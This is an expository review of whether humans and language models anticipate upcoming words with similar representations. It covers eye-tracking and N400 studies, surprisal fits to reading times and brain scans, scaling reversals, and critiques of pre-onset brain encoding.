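# Whether humans and language models anticipate upcoming words with similar representations

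## What it means to anticipate a word, in a brain and in a language model

People often anticipate upcoming words as they read or listen. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a similar-sounding task, assigning a probability to everything that could come next given the text so far. A brain and a model can predict the same word with very different internal states. Researchers have therefore begun to compare these states directly, using brain recordings and the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model.

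People's eye movements can show that they are anticipating a word. In an eye-tracking experiment, Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 listeners a picture of a boy sitting on the floor with a toy train, a toy car, a balloon and a birthday cake. Some heard "the boy will eat the cake" and others heard "the boy will move the cake". The boy could move any of the four objects, but he could eat only the cake. Across sixteen scenes built this way, listeners who heard verbs like "eat" first looked at the target an average of 85 milliseconds before its name began. Those who heard verbs like "move" first looked at it an average of 127 milliseconds after its name began. An eye movement can take up to 200 milliseconds to prepare, so in the "eat" sentences the typical listener was probably preparing it in the short pause between the verb and "the".

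The effect is real but moderate. Listeners who had to judge whether the sentence could apply to the picture looked at the target before its name on 54% of "eat" trials and 38% of "move" trials. When Altmann and Kamide told 24 new listeners that they need not pay particular attention to the sentences, these early looks fell to 32% and 18%, and with either verb the average first look came after the noun had begun. *Understanding Events by Eye and Ear* also raises the concern that the pause of about 200 milliseconds after the verb gave listeners extra time. Both kinds of sentence had the pause, so it bears on how early people looked and not on whether the verb guided them.

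A more serious doubt is whether the listeners anticipated a particular word. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) points out that the picture had already cut the options to a handful. The looks may therefore depend as much on the scene as on the language. On Altmann and Kamide's own account, the verb supplies a specification, roughly "something edible", and listeners match it against the things in view, which they can do without having the word "cake" in mind.

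### Measuring expectation in people

The 38% for "move" needs explaining, because that verb does not single out the cake. Altmann and Kamide, with Sarah Haywood, asked fifty other people to look at the scenes and finish fragments such as "the boy will move the". They named the target about twice as often as any other object. Psychologists call this a cloze task, and a word's cloze probability is the share of people who continue a fragment with that word.

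It is less clear how cloze probabilities relate to what any one person expects. In *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?*, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015) consider a fragment that 55% of people finish with one word, 25% with another and 20% with a third. Each person might expect a single word, with different people expecting different words, or every person might hold all three candidates at once, at those strengths. They think the evidence favours the second account, in which expectations are graded, but concede that experiments struggle to distinguish the two. A language model always computes a probability for every candidate, so its predictions are less like people's if people hold only one candidate at a time.

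Surprisal turns a probability into a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprisal is the bit. In the example above, the word with probability 0.55 has a surprisal of 0.86 bits, and the word with probability 0.20 has 2.32 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit. People read words of higher surprisal more slowly, and their brains respond to them more strongly.

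The best-known of those brain responses is the N400, a negative voltage measured at the scalp that begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produced a much larger response than "butter". They later found that the response shrinks steadily as cloze probability rises, even when all the words make sense.

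A small N400 has two possible explanations, because the N400, like reading time, is measured after the word appears. One is pre-activation, in which the brain represents some feature of the word (its meaning, grammar, sound or spelling) before the word arrives. The other is easier integration, in which the brain processes the word only after it arrives, and the word fits the sentence well. Timing does little to distinguish the two, because a reader's eyes rest on a word for only 200 to 250 milliseconds and have usually moved on by the time the N400 peaks. Surprisal doesn't settle the question either, since it began as a measure of how hard a word is to fit into the structure of a sentence.

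Kuperberg and Jaeger add that context must change the comprehender's state before the word arrives to have any effect. Few people would dispute that comprehension must be predictive in this minimal sense. Pre-activation is a much stronger claim and needs evidence from before the word, such as the early looks at the cake. In *Prediction during language comprehension*, Ryskin and Nieuwland review later work and conclude that integration may explain some of the findings but not all of them.

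### What a language model computes

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) from a fixed table. A stack of layers updates these vectors. In each layer, the vector at one position also takes in a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector for "eat" comes to contain information about "the boy will". The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

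The model multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by a readout matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. It then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives a probability for each token, and together these probabilities are called the output distribution. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Saying that a model "expects" a word means only that the word has a high probability in the output distribution.

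A language model's expectations need not resemble a person's. *surprisal is Not a Theory (2026)* lists the ten most likely completions from each of three older models for a sentence about Easter Island, whose ecosystem "was suffering from the effects of" something. The lists include "contamination" and "starvation", but also "its", a comma and a string of stray brackets. The paper also raises the question of how far the hidden states represent upcoming words themselves, and how far they represent something more abstract, such as a category of meaning. Altmann and Kamide were similarly unsure whether their listeners anticipated "cake" or only "something edible".

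In the cake example, the word after "eat" is "the", so a listener who looks at the cake on hearing "eat" is anticipating a word two places ahead. A language model's output distribution at "eat" covers only the next token, and "the" is a correct prediction. Any information about "cake" would have to be in the hidden state without appearing in the output. Such information is called lookahead, whatever its origin. It may or may not result from pre-caching, in which a model computes something early because it will help later.

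Researchers look for anticipation in language models using features and probes. A hidden state is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that represents something identifiable, such as a word, a topic or a rhyme sound. The further the hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* notes that researchers also use "feature" for single neurons and for the entries of a learned dictionary of directions. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify some property from hidden states. To test for anticipation, one could collect the hidden states at thousands of verbs, train a probe to predict the noun two words later, and test it on new sentences.

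A successful probe may have learned only to recognise the verb "eat", after which any food is a decent guess. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes detect correlations in hidden states, which need not be the variables that drive the model's behaviour. The model may not use the information a probe finds. *Learning to Read Out (2026)* therefore measures, on the same hidden state, how well a probe can recover the answer and how often the model's own readout favours it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the many kinds of information that researchers found with probes between 2016 and 2019, and urge care about what the presence of information alone can establish.

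### Understanding someone else's words and producing one's own

A listener who has heard "the boy will eat" has to guess how the speaker will continue, while the speaker does not. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes this difference using surprisal, which is zero for whoever creates the next word and above zero for whoever has to predict it. This oversimplifies human speakers, who often start a sentence without knowing how it will end, though they do at least have a message to convey.

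Ryskin and Nieuwland report that understanding and producing language activate much the same brain regions, yet some patients with brain damage largely keep their understanding while losing fluent speech, and a few show the reverse. Reading and writing can also be impaired separately. Some psychologists think that listeners predict by using their own production system without speaking. Martin, Branzi and Bar (2018) tested this idea in *Prediction is Production* by giving people a second task during reading that either did or did not occupy their speech. Ryskin and Nieuwland describe an experiment of this design in which people who kept repeating the syllable "ta" showed weaker N400 signs of prediction. This suggests that production plays some part in prediction, though perhaps not in all conditions.

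A language model has no such division. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, stresses that a single stack of weights both takes in text and produces it. When a model only reads, it still computes hidden states and an output distribution at every position, but the distribution goes unused unless a researcher uses it to calculate the surprisal of the actual next word. The model then receives the next token of the text, regardless of the probability the model gave it. When a model writes, a separate step picks a token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The same tokens produce the same hidden states in both cases, so those states don't record whether the model or someone else wrote the words.

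For this reason, Peyrichou's zero does not apply to models. A model's next token is undetermined until it is picked, so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.20 has a surprisal of 2.32 bits under the model's own distribution, whether the model or someone else wrote it.

This complicates comparisons with people. Most of the brain recordings come from people listening or reading, so the proper comparison is with a model processing existing text. But much of the most striking evidence from inside models comes from models generating text. A model composing a line of verse towards a particular rhyme is doing something closer to a poet's work than a reader's, so claiming that it resembles a reader's brain would require further argument.

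### Five things "similar" can mean

The depth of this similarity matters to interpretability, the effort to work out what models have learned by examining their insides. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different learning systems settle on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. If so, human concepts should be a good guide to what a model contains. Sharkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. One is that a small model learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms (sums of waves), whereas a person would count round the clock.

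Every result in this field bears on one of five kinds of similarity. They are ordered roughly from weak to strong, though a system could show a later kind without showing all of the earlier ones.

The weakest is having *the same expectations*, which means that people and the model give the same words the same probabilities. They can do this without having anything in common internally. A program that only counted how often "banana" follows "I purchased a" in a large body of text would also share some human expectations. The agreement is also incomplete. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that current models are much better than people at guessing the next word, partly because they have memorized facts that many readers never knew, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace.

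*The same information* about an upcoming word may also be recoverable from a brain and a model. For example, a probe might find "cake" in the model's hidden state before the word arrives, and a similar method might find it in a listener's brain activity. But neighbouring words carry information about one another. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a brain that only registers "Sherlock" already contains a clue to the next word without predicting anything. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues call these links stimulus dependencies in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. Anyone who finds an upcoming word in a brain or a model has to rule out these dependencies before calling it prediction.

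A stronger claim is that the brain and the model share *the same geometry*, meaning the same pattern of relations between words. Researchers can test this with representational similarity analysis. They might take the six pairs formed by "cake", "bread", "balloon" and "train", measure how similar the brain's responses are for each pair, do the same with the model's hidden states, and check whether the two sets of six numbers are correlated. The method is convenient because it doesn't require matching brain cells to entries in the model's vectors. But two systems could both represent "cake" and "bread" as similar and still use that information differently.

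Another possible meaning of "similar representations" is that a system uses *the same code before and after* the word. This is first a comparison within each system, between the state that anticipates "cake" and the state that "cake" itself produces. Ryskin and Nieuwland describe human prediction this way, with the mind taking on a state that resembles what is likely to come, so that little has to change when the word arrives. In a language model, a simple version of this comparison is between the input and output tables. The embedding table holds a vector for "cake" as an incoming token, and the readout matrix holds another for "cake" as a prediction. Some models, such as GPT-2, use one table for both, so the two vectors are identical. For models that learn the tables separately, Saldaña Ulloa measured how closely they match on a scale where unrelated tables score near 0 and identical ones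 score 1. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.35, well above chance but far from identical. These figures cover only the two tables, and the hidden states between them may behave differently.

The strongest kind of similarity is *the same causal role*, meaning that the representation of the upcoming word has the same effects in both systems. A hidden state or a brain can contain information that nothing depends on, so the test is to change the representation and see what happens. In a model, researchers can weaken the feature for "cake" or replace it with another and see whether the output changes. They cannot make such a specific change to a listener's representation of "cake". Making someone repeat "ta" disrupts the whole speech system, so it doesn't show what effect the expectation of one particular word had.

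## Whether people and models expect the same words

Researchers can compare people's expectations with a model's without examining the internal representations of either. They compute the model's surprisal for each word in a text and check whether people have more difficulty with higher-surprisal words, usually measured by a longer reading time or a larger N400. Both are measured after the word appears, which limits what researchers can learn from them about anticipation, but choosing the words carefully partly overcomes this limit.

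### Unexpected words that resemble the expected one

In 1999 Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas published an N400 experiment that varied how sentences ended. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* gives an example in which people want a hotel to look more like a tropical resort, so they line the driveway with rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips". Readers expect "palms". "Pines" and "tulips" have the same low cloze probability, yet "pines" produced a smaller N400 than "tulips".

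Federmeier and Kutas explain this by proposing that memory stores a category, such as trees, as a set of interrelated features, many of which its members share. A reader who expects "palms" has already activated features that pines share, so "pines" is easier to process than "tulips" even though the reader expected neither. The following year, Kutas and Federmeier (2000) concluded in their review *Electrophysiology reveals semantic memory use in language comprehension* that the left hemisphere in particular pre-activates the meaning of upcoming words, even if this strategy sometimes fails.

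This is better evidence for pre-activation than the ordinary link between cloze probability and the N400. "Pines" seems to benefit from resembling a word that never appears, so the reader must have supplied that word, or at least some of its meaning. Kutas and Hillyard had already found the effect in 1984. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", where most people expect "tea", the ending "coffee" produced a smaller N400 than "dog". Many later experiments have replicated the effect.

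The help could instead come from words the reader has already seen. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) discusses another of the 1999 items, about a hiker with cold, wet feet who will never again buy a cheap pair of "boots". "Sandals" is unexpected there but related to the earlier word "feet". If reading "feet" activates its features and they stay active for a few seconds, "sandals" will be easier to process without any prediction.

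### Surprisal and the N400

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) used a language model to test the two explanations against each other. They recorded brain activity from 50 people reading sentences one word at a time. They analysed 125 sentence openings, such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed". Each opening had four possible endings, and each reader saw only one of them. The percentages and ratings below are averages over all 125 openings.

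| Ending | Example | Cloze probability | Plausibility rating (1 = very plausible, 5 = very implausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | rest | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Related to the expected word | relaxation | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Unrelated but sensible | sun | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Implausible | airlines | 0% | 4.3 |

For each ending, they computed surprisal with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To measure how similar each ending was to its context, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier words in the sentence and took the angle between that average and the ending's embedding. They did this with two standard sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText.

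GPT-3's surprisal predicted the size of the N400 better than any other single measure. The test statistic, which is higher the more a measure improves the regression, was 126.6 for surprisal, 114.5 for people's plausibility ratings, 49.1 and 30.6 for the two similarity measures, and 31.6 for cloze probability. Cloze did badly partly because it barely separates the last three kinds of ending, whereas a model can assign different probabilities to very unlikely and extremely unlikely words. Adding either similarity measure to surprisal made almost no difference (0.4), but adding surprisal to either similarity measure improved the regression a great deal (96.3 and 77.8).

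Michaelov and colleagues take this as support for pre-activation over lingering similarity. It certainly counts against the idea that similarity to earlier words explains everything. But it is weaker evidence for pre-activation over easy integration because, as they acknowledge, words that are easy to fit into a sentence also tend to be predictable. The result also depends on how well embeddings capture similarity. Østergaard and colleagues measured similarity in ten ways, using data from 56 people reading Dutch texts of about 600 words. In 18 of their 20 regressions the evidence favoured no effect beyond predictability, and in the other two the evidence for an effect was very weak. However, greater similarity went with a smaller N400 under one kind of embedding and a larger N400 under another. Since the direction of the effect can change with the embedding, these results are a poor basis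 for ruling it out.

In the readers, "relaxation" and words like it produced almost the same N400 as "rest", despite a very large gap in cloze probability. GPT-3's surprisal did not fully capture this. Adding a measure of each ending's similarity to the expected word improved the fit a little, though not significantly once Michaelov and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. People may be anticipating a meaning where GPT-3's output favours a particular word. But GPT-3 does something similar to a lesser degree, since it assigned the related endings lower surprisal than the unrelated ones. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions* (2020) had already reported this pattern in older recurrent networks, which read a text by updating a single running summary.

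The shape of the relationship between the N400 and a word's probability is less settled. If the N400 depends on surprisal, a fall in probability from 50% to 25% should change it as much as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, because each adds one bit of surprisal. If it depends on the probability itself, the first fall should have 250 times the effect of the second, and context would help only with fairly likely words. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, Szewczyk and Federmeier reanalysed a series of experiments and found both kinds of effect.

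Surprisal does not always predict the size of the N400. "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" is absurd, but "eat" does not produce a larger N400, presumably because eggs, breakfast and eating are so closely associated. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) explains such cases by splitting surprisal into two parts. The first is how surprising the word is under a shallow, hasty interpretation of the sentence, and it predicts the N400. The remainder predicts the P600, a later positive voltage that peaks at around 600 milliseconds. The first link held in all three experiments tested and the second in two of them. A single number from a model can therefore correspond to two different processes in a reader, so a good fit does not by itself show a shared mechanism.

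### Better models, worse predictions of reading time

To test surprisal against reading times, researchers usually start with a regression that predicts how long people spend on each word from simple properties such as its length. They then add surprisal and measure how much better the regression fits the reading times. The times come from eye tracking or from self-paced reading, in which readers press a key to reveal each word.

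According to *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), earlier studies repeatedly found that models which predicted text better also predicted reading times better. This suggested that models were converging on human expectations. From around 2022, studies with larger models trained on more text found that the better models predicted reading times worse. Oh and Linzen find both patterns in a single family of models, where the fit to reading times first rises as the models get better at predicting text, then falls. They find the same curve in self-paced reading of stories and articles and in eye tracking of newspaper editorials.

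Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text separately to locate the turning point. Most models of ordinary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. Very small models never predicted them as well, so some capacity is necessary, but the amount of training text was mainly responsible for the decline. Two billion tokens is still far more than the 100 million words, at most, that an English-speaking child has met by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on as many as 15 trillion tokens, about 7,500 times the amount at the turning point.

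Rare words account for much of the poorer fit between larger models' surprisal and human reading times. A small model might give an obscure surname a probability of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits of surprisal, while a large model that identifies the subject from context might give it one half, or 1 bit. The large model's prediction is better, but most readers will still slow down at the name, and 1 bit of surprisal predicts little slowing. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, summarises evidence that larger models predict too little reading time for names and too much for function words such as "the" and "of". It also raises the possibility that the trend differs between genres, in which case any turning point in model size would depend on the texts people read.

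*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that larger models predict reading times less well because they had seen the test texts during training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests another explanation. It finds that neural models fit reading times best when their predictions most resemble those of an n-gram model, which estimates a word's probability by counting how often it has followed the previous few words. Perhaps reading speed mostly reflects simple statistics of neighbouring words, in which case a large model could have humanlike expectations that reading times don't reveal.

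There are also sentences where every model seems to do badly. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, report that surprisal underestimates how much people struggle with complex syntax. A well-known example is "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Readers often get badly stuck on sentences like this, but models predict only a mild slowdown.

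### Brain scans show the same decline

Reading times are an indirect measure, so the reversal might have been limited to them. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested whether it also appears in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They used 17 models from three families. An earlier study, with fewer models, had found no trend in either direction.

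Lin and Schuler's first dataset came from 78 people whose brains were scanned every two seconds while they listened to stories. Blood oxygen responds several seconds late and the response is spread out over time, so they spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds to match. They fitted regressions to half the data and tested them on a held-out quarter. The more parameters a model had, the worse its surprisal predicted activity in the brain's language regions (p < 0.01). The second dataset came from eight people reading short passages in one experiment and six people in another. For this dataset they used the surprisal of the last word of each sentence, and larger models again made worse predictions (p < 0.05).

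The first result is the more convincing of the two. When Lin and Schuler averaged the data across participants, the decline remained significant for the listeners but not for the readers. All the models were already old by 2025 and all the text was English. Still, the finding removes one easy way out, which was to say that eye movements and key presses are too crude to register a large model's human-like expectations. (Regressions that use models' hidden states in place of surprisal have shown larger models doing better, but they test something else.)

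Larger models had generally fitted N400 data better, however, which is why Michaelov and colleagues chose GPT-3. It fitted the N400 well despite 300 billion tokens of training, far beyond Oh's turning point. This may be partly because the test sentences were short and self-contained, with final words common enough for GPT-3 to represent each as a single token. Knowledge of obscure facts and a long memory would have helped it little with such sentences, though they would help with natural stories and newspaper articles.

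### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. In one passage they examine, the next word is "Carrington", the name of an astronomer. Llama 3 gives high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the right one, while the most frequent answers from 41 people show no such knowledge. Oh and Linzen expect the same problem with idioms and famous documents, which a model can memorise after seeing them a few times.

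Models and people also differ in their short-term memory of the text. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can draw on its hidden states for every earlier word in the text, and these do not fade. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict those words much less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Unfading memory may also explain why models handle "The old man the boat" so easily, since a system that keeps several interpretations available has little to correct when one turns out to be wrong.

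Some interventions support the idea that models predict words differently from people partly because they retain more of the preceding text. Surprisal fits reading times better when researchers limit a model to a few recent words or make it give more weight to recent ones. But when Thamma and Heilbron (2025) built human-like fleeting memory into transformers, the models learned language better and predicted reading times worse. Oh and Linzen themselves call the existing evidence observational and preliminary.

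In October 2025, Oh and Linzen proposed building models with more human limits. Models could be trained on no more than 100 million words, including speech to children, or made to unlearn facts that most readers don't know. Recurrent networks, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the text, could also replace transformers. Oh and Linzen also suspect that models concentrate too much probability on too few words. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born will find any plausible city fairly predictable, whereas a model is likely to put most of its probability on Tupelo. Training could reward a model for predicting words close in meaning to the actual next word, which would bring it closer to the readers who treated "relaxation" almost like "rest".

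An easier remedy for sharpness is to divide all the model's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier three-token example, a temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. This improves the fit to human data but leaves every hidden state unchanged, so a model's predictions can become more like people's without its internal representations becoming any more like theirs.

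Oh and Linzen also want experiments that test their explanation directly. Researchers could measure how fast people read sentences about real people and places, then ask them which of the facts they already knew. If long-term memory is the problem, a model should match readers who knew the facts better than readers who didn't. To test short-term memory, they suggest having people read texts that depend on recalling a list or a character's name, and varying how much text separates the first mention from the point of recall.

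### The same answers from different hidden states

*Surprisal is Not a Theory*, published in July 2026 by Buxó-Lugo, De Santo, Grobol, Hubbard and Jacobs, questions whether any such fit would explain much. It argues against a common defence of surprisal, that it is "representation-agnostic", meaning that a word's difficulty depends only on its probability in context and not on how a person or a model represents the sentence. The paper's experiments examine what produces the probabilities in three small models of similar size.

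The researchers compared three models' predictions with about 52,000 human answers to 3,085 sentence fragments. One fragment described a man who hated bees and ended with his fear of encountering a "hive", "swarm", "bee" or "nest", depending on the answer. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M predict the next token from the text so far. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so the researchers gave it each fragment with a blank at the end.

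They then used a technique called the logit lens to look at how each model's prediction develops from layer to layer. The technique applies the readout matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers as well as the last, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer.

In all three models, the match with human answers generally improved from layer to layer and was best in the final layer. The highest rank correlation with cloze probability was 0.452, for Pythia, so the model's ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the human ranking. GPT-2 and Pythia both matched the human answers somewhat better than RoBERTa did, but their final probabilities were much closer to each other than to the human answers. The Pearson correlation between the two models was 0.92, compared with 0.425 between Pythia and the human answers.

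Most of the agreement between models and people came from answers that many people gave. The match was much looser for rarer answers, partly because a word that one person in a hundred would produce may or may not appear in a human sample of that size. Even so, a fairly high overall correlation can hide substantial disagreement about every answer except the obvious one.

The models arrived at those answers in different ways. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of the human answers changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia they rose gradually. The researchers also used 2,398 fragments from natural texts to count how many of the top ten guesses at each layer were actual words. Pythia's guesses were mostly strings of brackets and symbols in the early layers, and became mostly words only in the later ones. RoBERTa started with words, shifted to word fragments and punctuation in its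 middle layers, and then returned to words. GPT-2 produced mostly words throughout, with a dip just before the end.

Some of this contrast may come from the lens. Unlike GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Pythia has separate input and output tables, which the researchers give as the likely cause. Applying the output table to Pythia's early layers produces gibberish, but those layers may still contain information about words in a form the table can't decode. Even so, the three models store their developing predictions in different forms, which is enough to support the paper's argument that similar probabilities can come from quite different internal processes.

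The researchers therefore object to making models less superhuman. Giving a model a worse memory changes the procedure that computes surprisal, and they don't think a better fit is a good reason to choose that change. They would rather ask why people's reading follows poorer statistics than the text makes available. As a warning, they point to the Natural Stories Corpus, a set of reading times cited by more than 120 papers. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned with the text by one word. Surprisal had still predicted them successfully, so anyone who took that success as evidence about how people process a particular word had been looking at the word next to it. The error shows how little a good fit can reveal about the process behind it, but it does not explain away the reversal, which also appears in eye tracking and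 brain scans.

If three language models of similar size can reach similar answers through different hidden states, a brain could too. Surprisal studies can therefore show that people and models share many expectations, especially about the most likely words, and where those expectations differ, but they cannot show that the representations are the same. A poor fit does not prove that the representations differ either, since Llama 3 might represent astronomers much as a person does but have learned more of their names. The "pines" result suggests that people anticipate features of meaning as well as whole words. A model's lower surprisal for related words is consistent with the same idea, but the output alone does not show whether shared features inside the model produced it.

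## Brain activity before a word during natural listening

If the brain pre-activates a word, brain activity should contain some trace of that word before the word begins. Since 2022, several groups have looked for such traces in people listening to ordinary stories. The listeners don't have to guess anything, and the stories weren't written to make particular words predictable. The researchers test whether a word's embedding can predict the brain activity recorded before that word began.

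### How an encoding model works

Software marks when each word in the story begins. The researchers extract the brain recording from two seconds before each onset to two seconds after it, and align the segments so that time zero is always the start of a word. They also give every word an embedding, such as its GloVe vector. For one sensor and one time, such as 300 milliseconds before onset, this produces thousands of pairs, each consisting of a word's embedding and the activity recorded at that time relative to the word.

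Next they fit a linear regression to most of the pairs. With an embedding of 50 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀, the regression finds the weights that come closest to satisfying

activity = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

They use these weights to predict the activity for the words left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. A correlation reliably above zero means the embedding contains some information about brain activity at that moment.

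This regression is called an encoding model. Researchers fit a separate one for each sensor and time point, often in steps of 25 milliseconds, and plot the correlations over time. The curve usually peaks within a few hundred milliseconds after word onset, while the brain is processing the word. Correlations above chance before onset are called pre-onset encoding.

### Encoding before the word begins

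The best-known result comes from *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast story while electrodes that surgeons had implanted for clinical reasons recorded their brain activity. This technique, electrocorticography (ECoG), gives a much cleaner signal than sensors outside the head. Of the 1,339 electrodes, 160 in the left hemisphere responded reliably to individual words.

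With GloVe vectors, the encoding models predicted brain activity better than chance from 800 milliseconds before word onset. Signal processing could have shifted later activity earlier by at most 93 milliseconds, far too little to explain this result. The models also fit activity before onset better for words among GPT-2's five most likely predictions than for other words, as one would expect if listeners pre-activate words more strongly when they are more confident.

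When Goldstein and colleagues replaced the GloVe vectors with GPT-2's hidden states, the models performed above chance as early as four seconds before word onset. Later papers usually report two seconds. The four-second result is hard to interpret because GPT-2's hidden state for a word also contains information about earlier words, which the listener had already heard. GloVe avoids this particular problem by giving each word the same vector wherever it appears.

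GPT-2's predictions were a reasonable stand-in for the listeners' expectations. Groups of 50 other people guessed each word of the same story from what came before it, and they were right 28% of the time on average. The share who guessed a word correctly correlated with GPT-2's estimate of how predictable that word was (r = 0.79).

One analysis examined words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2's top prediction was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Before the onset of such words, listeners' brain activity matched the embedding of the word GPT-2 had predicted, and after onset it matched the embedding of the word they heard. Goldstein and colleagues took this as clear evidence that the activity before onset reflects a prediction. They concluded that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word, but did not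 claim that the two use the same mechanism.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for anticipation beyond the next word in fMRI scans of 304 people listening to short stories. fMRI is too slow to separate the moments before and after a single word, so they instead predicted the scans from a language model's hidden states and found that adding information about later words improved the fit. This suggested that the brain anticipates language over several timescales.

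### Prediction by the regression instead of the brain

These results have a simpler explanation. Suppose a listener who predicts nothing hears a story that often mentions Sherlock Holmes, and one sensor responds strongly whenever the listener hears "Sherlock". A researcher fits an encoding model to the activity 300 milliseconds before each word. For most occurrences of "Holmes", the listener was hearing "Sherlock" at that moment, so the regression links the embedding of "Holmes" with strong activity. When "Holmes" comes up again among the held-out words, the model correctly predicts strong activity 300 milliseconds earlier, which looks like preparation for "Holmes" even though the activity is a response to "Sherlock".

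Because the regression has access to the whole text, it can use a later word's embedding to predict the brain's response to an earlier word. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number that has a correlation of 0.2 with the brain's response to that word and 0.4 with the previous word's number. If nothing else connects them, the later word's embedding will have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 with the response to the earlier word. This is weaker than the fit after onset but still above zero, as in the published curves.

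These stimulus dependencies could also explain the better fit for predictable words. When a word is easy to predict from the words before it, those earlier words are often easy to guess from it too, as with "Sherlock" and "Holmes".

Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026. They first repeated the original analysis with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their main recordings came from three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, or 85,719 words. Pre-onset encoding appeared in all three listeners, even when the researchers represented each word with a random vector, which identifies the word but contains nothing about its meaning. With GloVe vectors, the fit before onset was 17% to 46% better for predictable words than for unpredictable ones, depending on the listener. The absolute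 difference in correlation was only 0.004 to 0.011.

They then ran the same analysis on things that cannot predict upcoming words. In one version, they replaced the brain activity at each moment with the vector of the word the listener was hearing. With "You know my methods, Watson", the embedding of "methods" was used to predict the vectors for "You", "know" and "my". In another version, they replaced the brain activity with nine numbers describing the sound of the word: its energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. They did this for the Sherlock Holmes stories, for a second MEG dataset with 27 listeners, and for the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

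| What the upcoming word's embedding had to predict | Sherlock Holmes, 3 listeners | Short stories, 27 listeners | Podcast, 9 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity before onset | Above chance, better for predictable words | Above chance, no reliable difference | Above chance, better for predictable words |
| Speech sound before onset | Above chance, better for predictable words | Above chance, no difference | Above chance, better for predictable words |
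| Fixed word vectors before onset | Above chance, better for predictable words | Above chance, better for predictable words | Above chance, better for predictable words |

The brain results for the podcast come from Goldstein and colleagues. In every dataset, the brain activity showed the same pattern as the sound. The short stories were an exception in that both lacked the advantage for predictable words. Those stories used computer-generated speech, which the experimenters altered to weaken the acoustic links between words. Schönmann and colleagues see this as further evidence that the brain results follow the structure of the recording. They acknowledge that each of the 27 listeners also provided less than a tenth as much data, which could have hidden a small effect in the brain.

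In the podcast, 52% of predictable words followed content words such as nouns and verbs, compared with 45% of unpredictable words. Content words sound more varied than function words like "the", so Schönmann and colleagues drew 100 random samples in which the two groups were balanced in this respect. The sound still showed an advantage for predictable words.

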